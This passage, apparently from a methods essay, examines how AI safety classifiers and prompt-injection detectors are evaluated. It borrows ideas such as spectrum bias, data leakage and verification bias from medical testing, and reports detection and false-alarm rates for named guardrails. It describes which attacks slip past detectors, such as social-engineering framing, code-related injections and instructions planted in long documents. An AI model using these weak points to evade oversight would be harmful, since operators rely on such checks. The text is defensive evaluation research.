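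Screening is harder still. Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (*Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, 1975) tested the blood of 956 older residents of an Australian town for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) and followed their health records for four years. Of the 44 people who tested positive, 6 died of cancers associated with CEA. Of the 912 who tested negative, 18 developed such cancers. The test therefore picked out 6 of the 24 people with these cancers, or 25%, although some of the tumours may not have existed when the researchers took the blood.

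Healthy controls hide another weakness, false positives in people with other diseases. MacSween, Warner and colleagues (1972), in *Carcinoembryonic Antigen in Whole Serum*, also got positive results from people with lung cancer, breast cancer and some non-malignant diseases. But the controls of Carpelan-Holmström and colleagues had benign bowel diseases such as colitis and diverticulitis, and 90% of them tested negative, about the same as healthy blood donors. It's hard to know in advance which similar conditions will cause false positives.

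Ransohoff and Feinstein described the general problem in 1978, and *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how it arises. Most diseases lie on a continuum, and every test measures with some error, so most mistakes involve people near the cut-off. Severe cases are far above the cut-off and healthy controls are far below it, so including them in a study raises the measured sensitivity and specificity, respectively.

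In a hypothetical example, researchers evaluate a test for bacterial infection on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a general population where 10% have the infection, they fall to 72% and 92%. A family doctor who relied on the clinic figures would think a positive result meant a 78% chance of infection, when the true chance was 50%.

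Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the name "spectrum effect", because each pair of figures is correct for the people it came from. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, keep "bias" for differences that also alter the likelihood ratios, the factors by which a test result changes the odds of disease. "Spectrum effect" fits many classifier results. For example, a 97% detection rate measured on crude jailbreaks may be accurate for that kind of attack.

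### How large the effect is

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) draws on two large medical studies that measured how much the choice of patients changes reported accuracy. Both compare diagnostic odds ratios between studies with a given design flaw and studies without it. A relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3 means the flawed studies reported an odds ratio three times as high.

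The earlier study, from 1999, covered 218 test evaluations. It found a relative odds ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) for designs that recruited patients and a separate control group. The later study, from 2006, covered 487 studies in 31 meta-analyses and found a ratio of 4.9 for designs that compared severe cases with healthy controls. The larger figure deserves little weight because only five studies had that design and the interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, which is compatible with anything from a slight underestimate of accuracy to a very large exaggeration.

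The 2006 study also found a relative odds ratio of 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) for nonconsecutive recruitment, in which researchers do not enrol every eligible patient in turn. Pavlou and colleagues give an example from ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. Sensitivity was 70% when emergency clinicians scanned a consecutive series, but other studies with nonconsecutive samples reported 100%, perhaps because the researchers left out complex cases, patients who were hard to scan, or ambiguous results.

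An odds ratio is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it. A detection rate of 95% means odds of 95 to 5, or 19. If the choice of attacks had tripled those odds, the true odds would be 6.3 and the true detection rate 86%. The same calculation, with the false positive rate held fixed, gives:

| Reported detection rate | True rate if odds are inflated 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
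| 99% | 98.5% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| 95% | 92.7% | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 75.0% | 64.7% |
| 80% | 72.7% | 57.1% | 44.9% |

The change looks small at the top of the table, but the miss rate in the first row nearly triples, from 1% to 2.9%. The inflation could also affect results on benign inputs. A classifier with a reported detection rate of 95% and false positive rate of 1% would then have an actual false positive rate of 2.9%. If one input in a thousand is an attack, its positive predictive value would be 3.1% instead of 8.7%.

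These ratios are averages over medical tests, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable estimate for safety classifiers. The effect also varies a lot between tests. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, where accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without them.

Selection can also make a test look worse. In the 2006 study, selecting patients because a doctor had already referred them for the test had a relative odds ratio of 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9). This is probably because doctors don't refer obvious cases or people with little sign of disease, which leaves the cases that are hard to diagnose. A benchmark made entirely of borderline prompts would make a classifier look worse in the same way.

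### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that contamination, an overlap between test prompts and training data, may explain the fall.

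Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because the two sets contain very different shares of benign prompts. By the paper's counts, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were benign (38%), compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). A program that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of about 32 points, without having seen any of the prompts before.

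The published figures are enough to estimate detection rates. LlamaGuard-3-8B classified 51.1% of the public prompts correctly, or about 664. It allowed 97.3% of the benign prompts, which accounts for about 486 of those correct answers. The other 178 must be harmful prompts that it flagged, so it detected about 22% of the 800 harmful prompts. On the new set it was right 36 times, about 10 of them on benign prompts, so it flagged about 26 of the 135 harmful ones, or 19%. Its accuracy was 26 points lower on the new set than on the public prompts, but its detection rate was only about 3 points lower.

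Here are the results for six of the guardrails, assuming that each did equally well on benign prompts in both sets:

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
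| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

The assumption matters little, since there were only ten new benign prompts. Even if Qwen3Guard had wrongly flagged all ten, its detection rate on the new harmful prompts would be only 36%. So the three strongest guardrails did do much worse on the new set. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, but a small gap between the two sets doesn't make a guardrail good if it misses most attacks in both.

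Contamination may explain the drop, but the new prompts were also much subtler. One JailbreakBench prompt asks for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database. Young acknowledges that the gap does not prove contamination, and that the new prompts may favour attack styles their author expected to succeed.

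The paper's breakdown by category points towards subtlety. Five categories of new prompt used corporate or research framing, social engineering, multi-step scenarios or borderline questions. They make up 105 of the 145 prompts, and the guardrails were right on only about 15% of them. Yet average accuracy on the whole new set was about 37%. For both figures to hold, the guardrails must have been right on roughly nine in ten of the remaining 40 prompts, which included blunt commands to ignore instructions, direct requests for dangerous help and some benign prompts. Those 40 were just as new. (This estimate is rough, because it assumes that the breakdown covers the same nine guardrails as the comparison of public and new prompts.)

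Prompts weren't easy just because they were public, either. The guardrails misclassified 57% of the real-world jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, which had been circulating for years. Their error rates on JailbreakBench's plain requests were between 9% and 28%.

Contamination could still account for part of Qwen3Guard's 91%. To find out, an evaluator would need four groups of attacks: public and plain, public and subtle, new and plain, and new and subtle. If a guardrail did as well on new plain attacks as on public plain ones, memorisation would be a poor explanation for the fall in its score.

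Young's definition of an attack is also a problem. One prompt is an instruction to ignore a company's return policy and explain how to get a refund on an eight-month-old purchase. Another, a borderline case, is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Young scores guardrails as wrong for allowing borderline questions like this one, but a guardrail built to flag dangerous content arguably should allow it. Two annotators can agree closely on labels, as Young's did (kappa 0.89), while using a definition that the guardrail's developer never adopted. Part of the fall may therefore come from a change of target condition, as with ProtectAI v2's fall to zero.

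Young counted unreadable outputs as errors on both harmful and benign prompts, which also affects the figures. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B refused about 50% of harmful prompts, allowed 12.5%, and gave no usable verdict on most of the rest, sometimes answering the prompt as if it were a chatbot. Counting these outputs as errors gives a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 34%. No deployed system would have both rates. One that blocked unreadable outputs would detect about 88% of harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 34%, and one that let them through would detect 50% with a false positive rate of 26%.

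Medical researchers call Young's scoring "intention to diagnose", and it prevents them from quietly dropping awkward results. Pavlou and colleagues also recommend a table with a third row for indeterminate results. A guardrail evaluation needs that row because the operator decides what happens to those inputs.

### Benign inputs that look like attacks

It is less clear which benign prompts Young used than which attacks. The table of sources lists 500 ordinary conversations from OpenAssistant, 100 benign JailbreakBench prompts and 10 new ones, which add up to 610, but it gives the total as 510. The stated total for the whole table is also 100 too low, at 1,445 instead of 1,545. If the missing 100 are the JailbreakBench prompts, which cover the same topics as that benchmark's harmful requests, then nearly all the benign inputs were ordinary conversation, and a false positive rate measured on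 them would be like a specificity measured on healthy volunteers.

The best-known test of the harder case is NotInject, which Li and Liu (2024) built in *InjecGuard* from words that detectors associate with prompt injection. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts, and kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third each with one, two and three trigger words. In the paper's standard example, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning, and ProtectAI v2 labels the question an injection.

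Li and Liu report accuracy on each kind of input. Converted to error rates, their results include:

| Detector | False positive rate, other benign inputs | False positive rate, NotInject | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
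| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

The attacks are the same in both comparisons, so these figures show how much the benign set alone can change the result. Using the other benign inputs instead of NotInject multiplies the diagnostic odds ratio by 1.4 for LakeraGuard, 4.8 for ProtectAI v2 and 9.2 for Deepset. The medical average of 3.0 falls within that range. For Llama Guard 3, the same change lowers the ratio, because that model detects harmful content and a benign sentence containing "ignore" has none.

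Li and Liu describe ProtectAI v2's accuracy on NotInject, about 57%, as close to random guessing. The comparison is misleading because NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. For the same reason, Llama Guard 3's near-perfect score has to be read alongside its detection rate of 28%.

InjecGuard, built by the team that made NotInject, is the only injection detector in the table that does better on NotInject than on other benign inputs. Its training may explain why. The team looked for single words that an earlier version wrongly flagged, then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 benign training sentences containing one, two or three of them. They did not train InjecGuard on NotInject itself, but they made these sentences in much the same way as the test.

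Shire and Kim found that this kind of training helps less than it appears to. Of their 1,472 benign look-alikes, they wrote 600 to fixed guidelines and took 872, on security-related topics, from public collections. When they added hand-made look-alikes similar to the 600 to the training data, false positives on the 600 almost disappeared, but most of those on the 872 remained. Neither adding more examples nor moving the threshold closed the gap. Even at the most favourable threshold, the best of their three detectors flagged 23% of the look-alikes from public collections on average. A developer who tests only on look-alikes made by the same method as the training data would probably conclude that the training had solved the problem.

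More recent guardrails, at least those that screen for harmful content, do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. WildGuard's rate rose from 0.9% to 2.7%, and a Granite model's from 1.8% to 10.6%. The paper's own LLaDA-Guard and Google's ShieldGemma flagged nothing. Each group has only 113 prompts, so 3.5% is four false alarms. NotInject may also be too easy for these models, since they don't screen for trigger words from prompt injections.

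Benign inputs can be difficult for reasons other than trigger words. *LongPIBench* (2026) tests detectors on long documents of the sort an AI agent might have to read. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% of the benign inputs in a résumé-screening task, 75% in a paper-reviewing task and 95% in an email-summarising task. Its predecessor flagged at most 4%, but missed 42% of the attacks on résumés and 62% of those on papers. Two other detectors flagged every input in those two tasks, and another two flagged none, so they missed every attack. A false positive rate measured on short chat messages would have been little use to anyone building these applications.

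### Sampling traffic and adding hard cases

The most direct way to protect against spectrum bias is to take inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used. Clinical researchers usually settle for a consecutive series because, as Pavlou and colleagues explain, random sampling requires a complete list of eligible patients, which is rarely available. AI companies often have the equivalent in their logs. A random sample from several months of traffic is better than a consecutive run of the same size, which might cover only an hour and consist largely of one person's repeated attempts. However, outside evaluators don't have the logs, and privacy rules may prevent a company from reading its own.

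Random traffic is a better source of benign inputs than of attacks because it contains so few attacks, so evaluators have to collect attacks separately or sample some kinds of input more heavily. Usher-Smith and colleagues advise making a case-control sample as similar as possible to the intended-use population. For a filter that screens emails, the benign inputs should be emails, including ones that legitimately contain instructions ("please forward this to accounts by Friday"). General chat prompts from a public dataset are a poor substitute. Shire and Kim found that the collection a benign prompt came from affected the false positive rate even after they accounted for the prompt's injection-like structure.

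Hard cases belong in the sample too, but as separate strata, meaning groups that the evaluator defines in advance and reports separately. In an invented example, an email filter has these false positive rates:

| Kind of benign message | Share of benign traffic | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 0.5% |
| About security | 2% | 30% |
| With a long attachment | 1% | 40% |

Weighted by traffic, the overall false positive rate is 0.97 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 30% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 1.5%. Testing only ordinary messages would give 0.5%, and a test set with equal numbers of each kind would give 23.5%. Two-thirds of the false alarms come from 3% of the messages, so a company whose staff write about security all day would see a much higher rate than the average. If the rates were reported by stratum, that company could calculate its own overall rate from its own traffic shares. Shire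 and Kim say that their look-alike sets are stress tests and do not estimate the false positive rate in use.

Attacks are harder to weight because nobody knows what proportion of next month's will use role-play, encoded text or planted instructions, and attackers will move towards whatever gets through. An average detection rate over strata is therefore less useful than the individual rates, especially the lowest. One of Shire and Kim's detectors was nearly perfect on most subjects but caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about code. Another kept its detection rate on legal text, but its false positive rate rose to 25%. An evaluation that reported only one of these rates by stratum would miss one of these failures.

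Evaluators should use a written rule to assign inputs to strata before they run the classifier. Shire and Kim sorted injections into six types with an automatic rule that assigns each prompt to the first type it matches. Two people who labelled a sample of 150 by hand agreed on 81%, which is good enough for a rough diagnosis but leaves some uncertainty about differences between types. Strata can also overlap. For example, messages about security may be longer than average. Usher-Smith and colleagues suggest logistic regression to separate such factors.

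Building a hard stratum from an existing classifier's mistakes biases the comparison against that classifier, because the inputs are all difficult for it but may not be for others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* made judges look worse in a similar way, by keeping harmless responses that had already fooled StrongREJECT.

Prompt injections have something like the stages of a cancer. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses submissions to LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant act against its user. The data show how far each attempt got: whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the attack got past the defences, whether the assistant called a tool, and whether it sent the right content to the right address. Only 0.8% of submissions in the first phase and 0.3% in the second succeeded completely, so a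 detector could catch 99% of the first-phase submissions and still miss every one that succeeded. Reporting the detection rate separately for each stage, as cancer researchers do, would reveal those misses.

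## Keeping test data apart from development data

Even a test set with a sensible mix of attacks and benign inputs can give a misleading detection rate if developers used the same data to build the classifier. This contamination can come from using test data for training, tuning or choosing between versions. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models and security, found contamination, which it calls data leakage, in 57% of the papers it covered.

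### How test data gets into a classifier

Suppose a test set contains a role-play jailbreak that ends by asking how to forge a passport. The training data might contain the identical prompt, which a text search finds in seconds. A near-duplicate, with a typo or a few changed words, is a little harder to find. The training data might instead contain the same role-play with a different request at the end, or other prompts by the same author or text-generating program. Overlap is harder still to notice when the training and test prompts come from the same source dataset, because the prompts differ but the dataset's makers worded and formatted them in similar ways.

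Pretraining can contaminate a test without leaving any trace in the developer's own files. Most classifiers start from a general language model, whose pretraining data may include the public test set. In *Gate AI*, a vendor's account of how it tests its detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) consider this almost certain for public prompt-injection datasets such as BIPIA.

Developers can also contaminate a test set by using it repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a classifier all truly detect 90% of attacks, and the developer tries each on the same 200 attacks. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 94% by luck. A developer who keeps that version and reports its score overstates the detection rate by about four points, even though no test prompt entered the training data.

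Searching a detector's training data for copies of test items isn't enough, as PIGuard's results show. BIPIA divides its attack texts into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 non-code attacks from the training half in PIGuard's training data and none from the test half, so a text search would have found no copies of the test half. Yet PIGuard still detected 95.1% of injections when tested on that half alone, compared with 97.9% on both halves together and 2.1% on AgentDojo. The two halves come from the same generator, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of emails, tables and code.

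Training on the wording of an attack seems to matter less. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in another benchmark, InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in the product names of a simulated online shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those with an unfamiliar one. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were unfamiliar.

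Developers need not avoid training data that resembles real traffic. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, had the highest detection rates on both of Liu's agent benchmarks (82.2% and 100%). Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack texts in the five training sources most likely to contain them. Test results are misleading when the test set resembles the training data more closely than real traffic does.

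### The Baszta audit

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a classifier for harmful Polish text that they built at the company Billennium. They trained it on 26,248 texts, mostly from public collections. Before reporting results on six public benchmarks, they searched the training data for every benchmark item, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces.

| Benchmark | Items | Found in training data | What they did |
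|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | Excluded it |
| PL-Guard, adversarial version | 900 | 765 | Excluded it |
| KLEJ CBD | 1,000 | 149 | Dropped the matches |
| BAN-PL | 24,000 | 461 | Dropped the matches |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | Used all of it |
| PolyGuard-PL | 1,725 | 0 | Used all of it |

The training data included both PL-Guard test sets as ordinary sources, under their own names. Comparing the list of training sources with the list of benchmarks would have revealed the overlap without any text matching.

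On PL-Guard, Baszta distinguished unsafe from safe text with an F1 of 0.997 and a false positive rate of 1.0%. Górski and colleagues published those figures as an example of memorisation and left them out of their claims. On the four benchmarks they kept, F1 was between 0.56 and 0.67 and the false positive rate was between 10% and 86%. The difference can't be attributed to memorisation alone, because the benchmarks also define harm differently (the "neutral" class in BAN-PL, for example, contains a lot of profanity). But a team that hadn't checked for memorisation could have published the 0.997 as a valid result in good faith.

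Górski and colleagues point out that the audit looked only for identical text. KLEJ CBD comes from the PolEval corpus, which also supplied some of the training data, so the 851 items left after removing 149 copies still share a source with that data. Baszta had its largest lead over Sójka, the rival system in the paper, on this benchmark (an F1 of 0.67 against 0.44), and I would not treat that result as an independent test. A shared source doesn't guarantee an advantage, though, because BAN-PL also supplied training data and Sójka scored higher on that benchmark.

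The team used its main test set, Gadzi Język, to choose the underlying language model and select the final version, and wrote synthetic training prompts to imitate its style. None of the test set's 520 prompts appeared in the training data, and the team calls the results on it uncontaminated, but they acknowledge that selecting the final version on it biases those results. Three versions of Baszta performed about equally on the four independent benchmarks, and the team concluded that the differences they had seen on Gadzi Język did not generalize.

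### Brain scans and the effect of removing duplicates

Medical imaging researchers have a similar problem. Two MRI slices through the same tumour are different files, so a search for duplicates won't match them, but a network trained on one is more likely to classify the other correctly. Researchers usually address this with patient-level splitting, which puts all of a patient's images in either the development data or the test data.

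*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) checked three public collections of brain scans used in much of the research on tumour classification. In the most widely used collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. Of the 201 test images that could be traced to a patient, 192 (95.5%) came from patients who also had images in the training set. One of the collection's sources had 3,064 slices from only 233 people, so a random split by image was almost certain to put slices from the same person in both sets.

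The team trained nine kinds of network and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. It rose by an average of 0.009 when the team removed the 460 duplicate images, and the best network scored 0.950 both with and without them.

This is easier to understand with a formula. If a share *q* of the test set has leaked, and a classifier is right on a share *m* of the leaked items and *d* of the rest, then

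reported accuracy = *qm* + (1 − *q*)*d*,

which exceeds *d* by *q*(*m* − *d*). With *q* at 28.8%, a model that was right on 70% of new items and had memorised every leaked one would score 78.6%. *Chasing Shadows* produced this effect on purpose, by adding growing shares of a test set to the training data of models that look for vulnerable code. Their F1 rose almost in a straight line with the share leaked. The brain-scan networks did no better on the leaked images than on the others, so there was nothing to inflate. Vangala and colleagues suggest that the leaked images may have been harder, that training was too short for memorisation, or that the task was already easy for other reasons.

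The stable scores don't show that the test was sound. Images left after the clean-up could still come from patients in the training set. The tumour-free scans also came from a different collection than the tumour scans, so an image's source still revealed much of the answer. A simple model given only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.989 for the best network, which was given the scans. The networks weren't given the file properties, so this doesn't prove that they relied on the source, but the benchmark can't rule it out.

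External validation, which means testing on data from another hospital or research group, is meant to expose such problems, but 82.9% of the second collection, SARTAJ, was already in the first. A study that trained a model on the first collection and "externally validated" it on SARTAJ would mostly be testing on training images. On the 559 SARTAJ images that remained after the team removed the overlap, balanced accuracy was 0.030 lower on average. Even this lower accuracy may be an overestimate, because SARTAJ was one of the sources of the first collection, and the remaining images could still share patients or scanners with it.

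### Leaving out whole datasets

Text datasets have an equivalent of a scanner. Fomin measured its effect on linear probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The main experiment used logistic regression on activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the end of the user's message. The data were 18 public datasets with about 105,000 inputs, 47% of them malicious.

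Fomin first ran the usual test, five-fold cross-validation, which divides all the inputs at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The area under the ROC curve was 0.996. Fomin then tested on each dataset after training only on the others. The area fell to 0.912, so the chance of ranking a random benign input above a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The area was 0.997 on a conventional held-out test set, which did not reveal the problem because its inputs came from the same datasets as the training data.

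| Language model | Cross-validation | Whole dataset left out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The two areas in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

The gap varied a lot between datasets. On mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, the Llama probe detected 99.5% of attacks when it had trained on other mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it had not. On safeguard, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, but that is unlikely to explain the 20-point difference on mosscap.

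Fomin's explanation is that a classifier can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17. Six of these contained only attacks and five contained only benign inputs. A classifier could label every message in the Enron email collection correctly by recognising the collection's style, without having learned anything about injections. To test whether this was possible, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset an input came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts, and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations. Always naming the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

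This shows that the information was available, but not that the attack classifiers used it. Fomin removed 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts, but the area under the curve changed by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that these features caused the gap. Removing the 16 activation directions that best identified datasets lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, so some of the same information probably also helps to recognise attacks.

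I think the gap also has other causes. Leaving out mosscap removes nearly all the password-extraction attacks from training, so the probe faces a new type of attack as well as a new source. Datasets also define attacks differently, and a classifier that has learned one definition will make "errors" under another. The overall figure of 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and their scales may not match, which alone could lower the figure. Still, any of these would also be a problem for a developer who relied on the 0.996.

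Fomin describes several limits of the method. It uses fixed collections of attacks, so it doesn't measure how well a classifier handles attackers who adapt. It overestimates the classifier's performance if the datasets resemble each other, and may overestimate or underestimate it if they don't resemble real traffic. It also requires training a new classifier for each dataset, which an outsider can't do with a finished product.

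Leaving out whole datasets can still leave test prompts in the development data, because two datasets may share a prompt. About 10.5% of Fomin's inputs, all of them benign, had an exact copy in another dataset, although the paper says that leaving out whole datasets eliminates this leakage. Removing the copies would probably widen the gap slightly.

### Testing on later attacks

Clinical researchers also use temporal validation, where they develop a test on patients from one period and evaluate it on patients from a later one. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) applied this to jailbreak detection, using 3,900 attacks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

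That is probably an easy test. Piet and colleagues drew many of the attacks from archived copies of a website where people voted on jailbreaks, choosing popular ones more often. A template that stayed popular could appear in both the training month and the later months, so the miss rate on new templates alone might be well above 5.5%. The benign prompts came from a different source, so the detector may also have used the kind of shortcut Fomin describes.

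The team found that retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When a detector changes every week, its detection rate can change too, so evaluators need to record the date of the detector version and the dates of the attacks.

### A procedure for separating the data

No single check covers every kind of overlap, but evaluators can combine several, starting with the cheapest:

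| Step | What it can find or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List every source used for training, tuning and selection, including the sources of each dataset | Test sets included by name; datasets built from one another | Copies under other names; undisclosed pretraining data |
| Match exact text | Identical items | Almost any edit |
| Match near-duplicates | Edited copies; long shared templates | Paraphrases, translations and short templates |
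| Keep related items on the same side of a split | Variants of one attack in both training and test data | Relationships that nobody recorded |
| Hold out whole sources | The habits of one dataset | Habits that several datasets share; pretraining |
| Collect attacks after the training cutoff | Copies in training or pretraining data | Old templates in new attacks |
| Seal a test set and use it once | Repeated selection | Overlap that existed before it was sealed |

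The first step also provides much of what the STARD-AI checklist requires about training, validation and test data (items 15b, 25 and 29).

Near-duplicate matching can miss jailbreaks that share a template when the template is short. Goehausen and Sousa break each prompt into overlapping five-character pieces and compute the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct pieces that two prompts share divided by the number found in either. They treat 0.8 or more as a near-duplicate. Two jailbreaks with the same 1,000-character role-play and different 50-character requests at the end have a similarity of about 0.91, so the check links them. If the role-play were only 100 characters long, the similarity would be about 0.49 and the check would miss the match.

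Injections are harder to check for overlap because most of the text belongs to the document rather than the attack. Two unrelated 2,000-character emails with the same 100-character instruction planted in them have a similarity of about 0.02. Two copies of the same email with different instructions at the end have a similarity of about 0.91. Evaluators should therefore search for the attack and the surrounding document separately, as Liu did with the opening characters of each.

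Comparing meanings instead of characters can find paraphrases. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) screened 14 safety datasets for both verbatim overlap and similarity of embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and required every dataset to pass both checks. Its threshold for a strong paraphrase was an embedding similarity of 0.85. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, reports that at least 99.7% of its test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to every training instruction. These thresholds aren't interchangeable because the two papers used different embedding models. *StepGuard* also notes that similarity can't show whether an overlap helped the classifier.

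A matching tool can also flag items that aren't duplicates. Vangala and colleagues tried a common image-matching method on a set of chest X-rays that had no duplicates, and it flagged 93% of the test images. Evaluators of text classifiers could run a similar control by matching two collections they know are unrelated. Otherwise, they may discard good test items because all emails look somewhat alike.

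*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no near-duplicates between its three sources of injections and concluded that leakage did not explain the differences in performance between them. The absence of near-duplicates rules out copied text between sources, but not shared templates that fall below the similarity threshold or overlap with pretraining data. Within one source, deepset, 4.4% of items had a near-duplicate, so a random split of that dataset could put near-duplicates in both the development and test data.

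When jailbreak data is split by group, the equivalent of a patient might be a template, an author or a session. Goehausen and Sousa group chunks of the same prompt with their near-duplicates, then compare the F1 from grouped and ungrouped splits. This is a sensible way to estimate how much leakage raises F1, though their headline results still come from the ungrouped split.

Another of their checks cannot detect leakage. They shuffled the correct labels and confirmed that the detector's existing verdicts matched the shuffled labels no better than chance. A detector that had memorised every test item would also pass, since its verdicts would match the original labels and not the shuffled ones. Retraining on shuffled labels could reveal test rows that had been included in the training data along with their labels. They mention this version but don't include it in their routine checks.

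### When the vendor does not disclose its training data

Outsiders cannot carry out most of this procedure. Liu could audit the training data of only two of fifteen detectors. Górski and colleagues removed Baszta's training texts from the benchmarks before comparing it with other companies' classifiers, but they could not remove the texts those classifiers had trained on.

If the vendor publishes a training cutoff, dates can help show that the test attacks weren't in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the language models Liu used as a detector, has training data that ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo was released. It detected 55.3% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false positive rate, and it can't have memorized them in training. If the vendor gives only a release date, it is safer to use attacks first written after that date, provided the vendor hasn't updated the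 product since.

Evaluators can also write new attacks, but these need to match the old ones in difficulty and target condition. Young's attacks did not match in difficulty, and the comparison by Neves and colleagues did not match in target condition. Evaluators can pair each public attack with a new one that has the same goal, length and degree of disguise. If the classifier performs consistently worse on the new attacks, that would be reasonable evidence of contamination.

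A vendor that won't publish its data might still agree to search it. The evaluator could send coded fingerprints (hashes) of passages from the test set, and the vendor could report how many match. This would find only exact copies, and the evaluator would have to trust the vendor's answer. Without such a search, the report should list the overlap as unknown. Goehausen and Sousa treat competitors' self-reported scores as upper bounds because the overlap is unknown.

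Testing a hosted classifier reveals a secret test set to the vendor, because the evaluator has to send every prompt to the vendor's servers. The vendor may keep the prompts and train the next version on them. An evaluator who expects to test that version should hold back part of the set or write new attacks for each round.

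## Checking what the classifier let through

A developer who wants test data that wasn't used in training could use the classifier's live traffic. The staff who handle its alerts already read what it flags and label each case as a real attack or a false alarm. But they have no routine reason to read the traffic it doesn't flag, which includes the attacks it missed, so a detection rate calculated from their labels will be too high.

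Medical researchers call this verification bias and distinguish two forms. In partial verification, some people who take the test never receive the reference standard. In differential verification, everyone receives a reference standard, but people who test positive get a different one from people who test negative.

### Biopsies after a normal scan

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical cancer screening programme that scans 500 people. Doctors recommend a biopsy to everyone with an abnormal scan, and most of those patients agree. Few people with a normal scan have a biopsy.

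| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

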